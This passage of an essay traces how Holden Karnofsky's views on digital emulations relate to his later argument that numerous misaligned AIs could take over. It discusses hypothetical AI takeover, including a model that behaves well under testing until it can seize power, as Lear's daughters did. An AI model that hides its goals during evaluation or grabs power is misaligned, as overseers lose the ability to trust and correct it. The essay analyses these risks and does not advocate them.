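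We can allow for this by comparing only the passages where he considers whether the resulting world would be good. Even there, he worries about different victims. In 2021 he mainly wants to protect digital people, who he says in the FAQ would soon be most of the population and should matter to us as much as biological humans. He treats a sudden loss of power by biological humans as a background fact. In 2022 he grants that AIs may deserve rights, but the harm he describes falls on humans and on what they value, and their sudden loss of power is the central event.

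So his judgement about who mattered probably influenced which harms he noticed and which population had to prove itself safe. But the assumption of hostility did more to make the 2022 population count as a disaster, and he could have made that assumption about any kind of mind.

### Karnofsky's second thoughts

In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky still thought numbers were enough to justify extreme concern. He said he could make the whole case while assuming that no AI would ever be smarter than a human, because there could be so many AIs, with different values from ours.

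He was less sure that a takeover would kill everyone. If AIs were expanding through the galaxy, leaving humans a pleasant life on Earth might take only a tiny fraction of their resources. Their goals might also be distorted but not alien. He pointed out that evolution favoured people who had many descendants, and that although people then invented contraception, most still want children and love the ones they have. A badly trained model might similarly keep some interest in what its developers wanted it to care about.

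This weakens the contrast between the two kinds of population. In 2022 he had warned of goals with essentially nothing human in them. If there are many degrees between such goals and ours, some trained models might resemble us more than a heavily edited emulation does.

He also said that nobody knew which goals current training methods would produce, and that continuing to use them could go fine or disastrously. He used *King Lear* to explain why tests might not settle the question. Two of Lear's daughters declare great love for him until he gives them his kingdom, and then they turn on him. A model might likewise behave well until it had a chance to take power. The daughters are human, so the same problem could arise with emulations, although we would know much more about the kinds of motives they might be hiding.

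Karnofsky disagreed more strongly with the idea that all would be well if AIs did exactly what people wanted. A cruel head of state might control the AIs, and he saw no reason to think such a person would become nice after being "mind uploaded". People might also mistreat digital minds, or build minds that could never question a religion or an ideology. He had listed abuse and permanent tyranny as dangers of a world of digital people in 2021, and he now listed them as dangers of aligned AI too.

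He was most worried about speed. He said he wouldn't be very worried if AI had spent a decade slightly below human ability, a decade at about our level and a decade slightly above it, because people could adapt. Emulations would cause the same problem if they arrived suddenly, since their human origin wouldn't give governments any more time to write laws.

Having large numbers of AIs could also help. Karnofsky thought that a huge workforce of AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months, provided they were willing to do the work and could not yet harm us. Salamon had hoped for much the same from fast emulations. Safe AIs might also outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals.

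Karnofsky made one remark that counts against explaining his position mainly by who inherits the distant future. Some philosophers argue that future generations are so numerous that they outweigh almost everything else. Karnofsky said he gave this view only a minority of the weight in his moral thinking, and that he worked on AI because the risks seemed close enough to matter even without this view. People alive today have reason to fear a violent takeover whether or not the attackers count as their descendants.

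### Did the emulation argument become the AI argument?

In the 2021 FAQ, Karnofsky said that thinking about digital people helps us form intuitions about how productive and powerful advanced AI could be, and he promised to discuss this later. He credited *The Age of Em* in the 2021 post and thanked Shulman for discussing the 2022 post with him. This suggests that arguments about copying emulations influenced how he thought about copying trained models.

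The evidence doesn't show much more than that. He took the numbers in the 2022 calculation from Cotra and called the point that AI could defeat humanity "unoriginal". He didn't cite Hanson's 1994 essay or Shulman's paper on superorganisms there. We can't tell from his thanks for a discussion what was discussed. He had already separated the two outcomes in the 2021 post, where the diagram at the top included a "World of Misaligned AI" as well as digital people. That is consistent with his judgement coming before the argument about numbers, but he might have separated the outcomes because he thought misaligned AIs were more likely to attack.

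Wiblin told Karnofsky in 2023 that hardly anyone had made the argument from sheer numbers, and partly blamed himself and others for concentrating on superintelligence. Yet Hanson had described a population explosion of copied human workers nearly thirty years earlier. Perhaps people who worried about AI overlooked it because a world full of human minds didn't sound like a disaster. Or they may have found one brilliant machine easier to imagine than a billion ordinary ones. Critch and Krueger set emulations aside for practical reasons, so someone could deliberately leave them out without approving of them. To show that approval caused the omission, a historian would need letters, drafts or interviews in which someone saw that Hanson's population could overpower everyone else and dismissed the danger because its members were our descendants.
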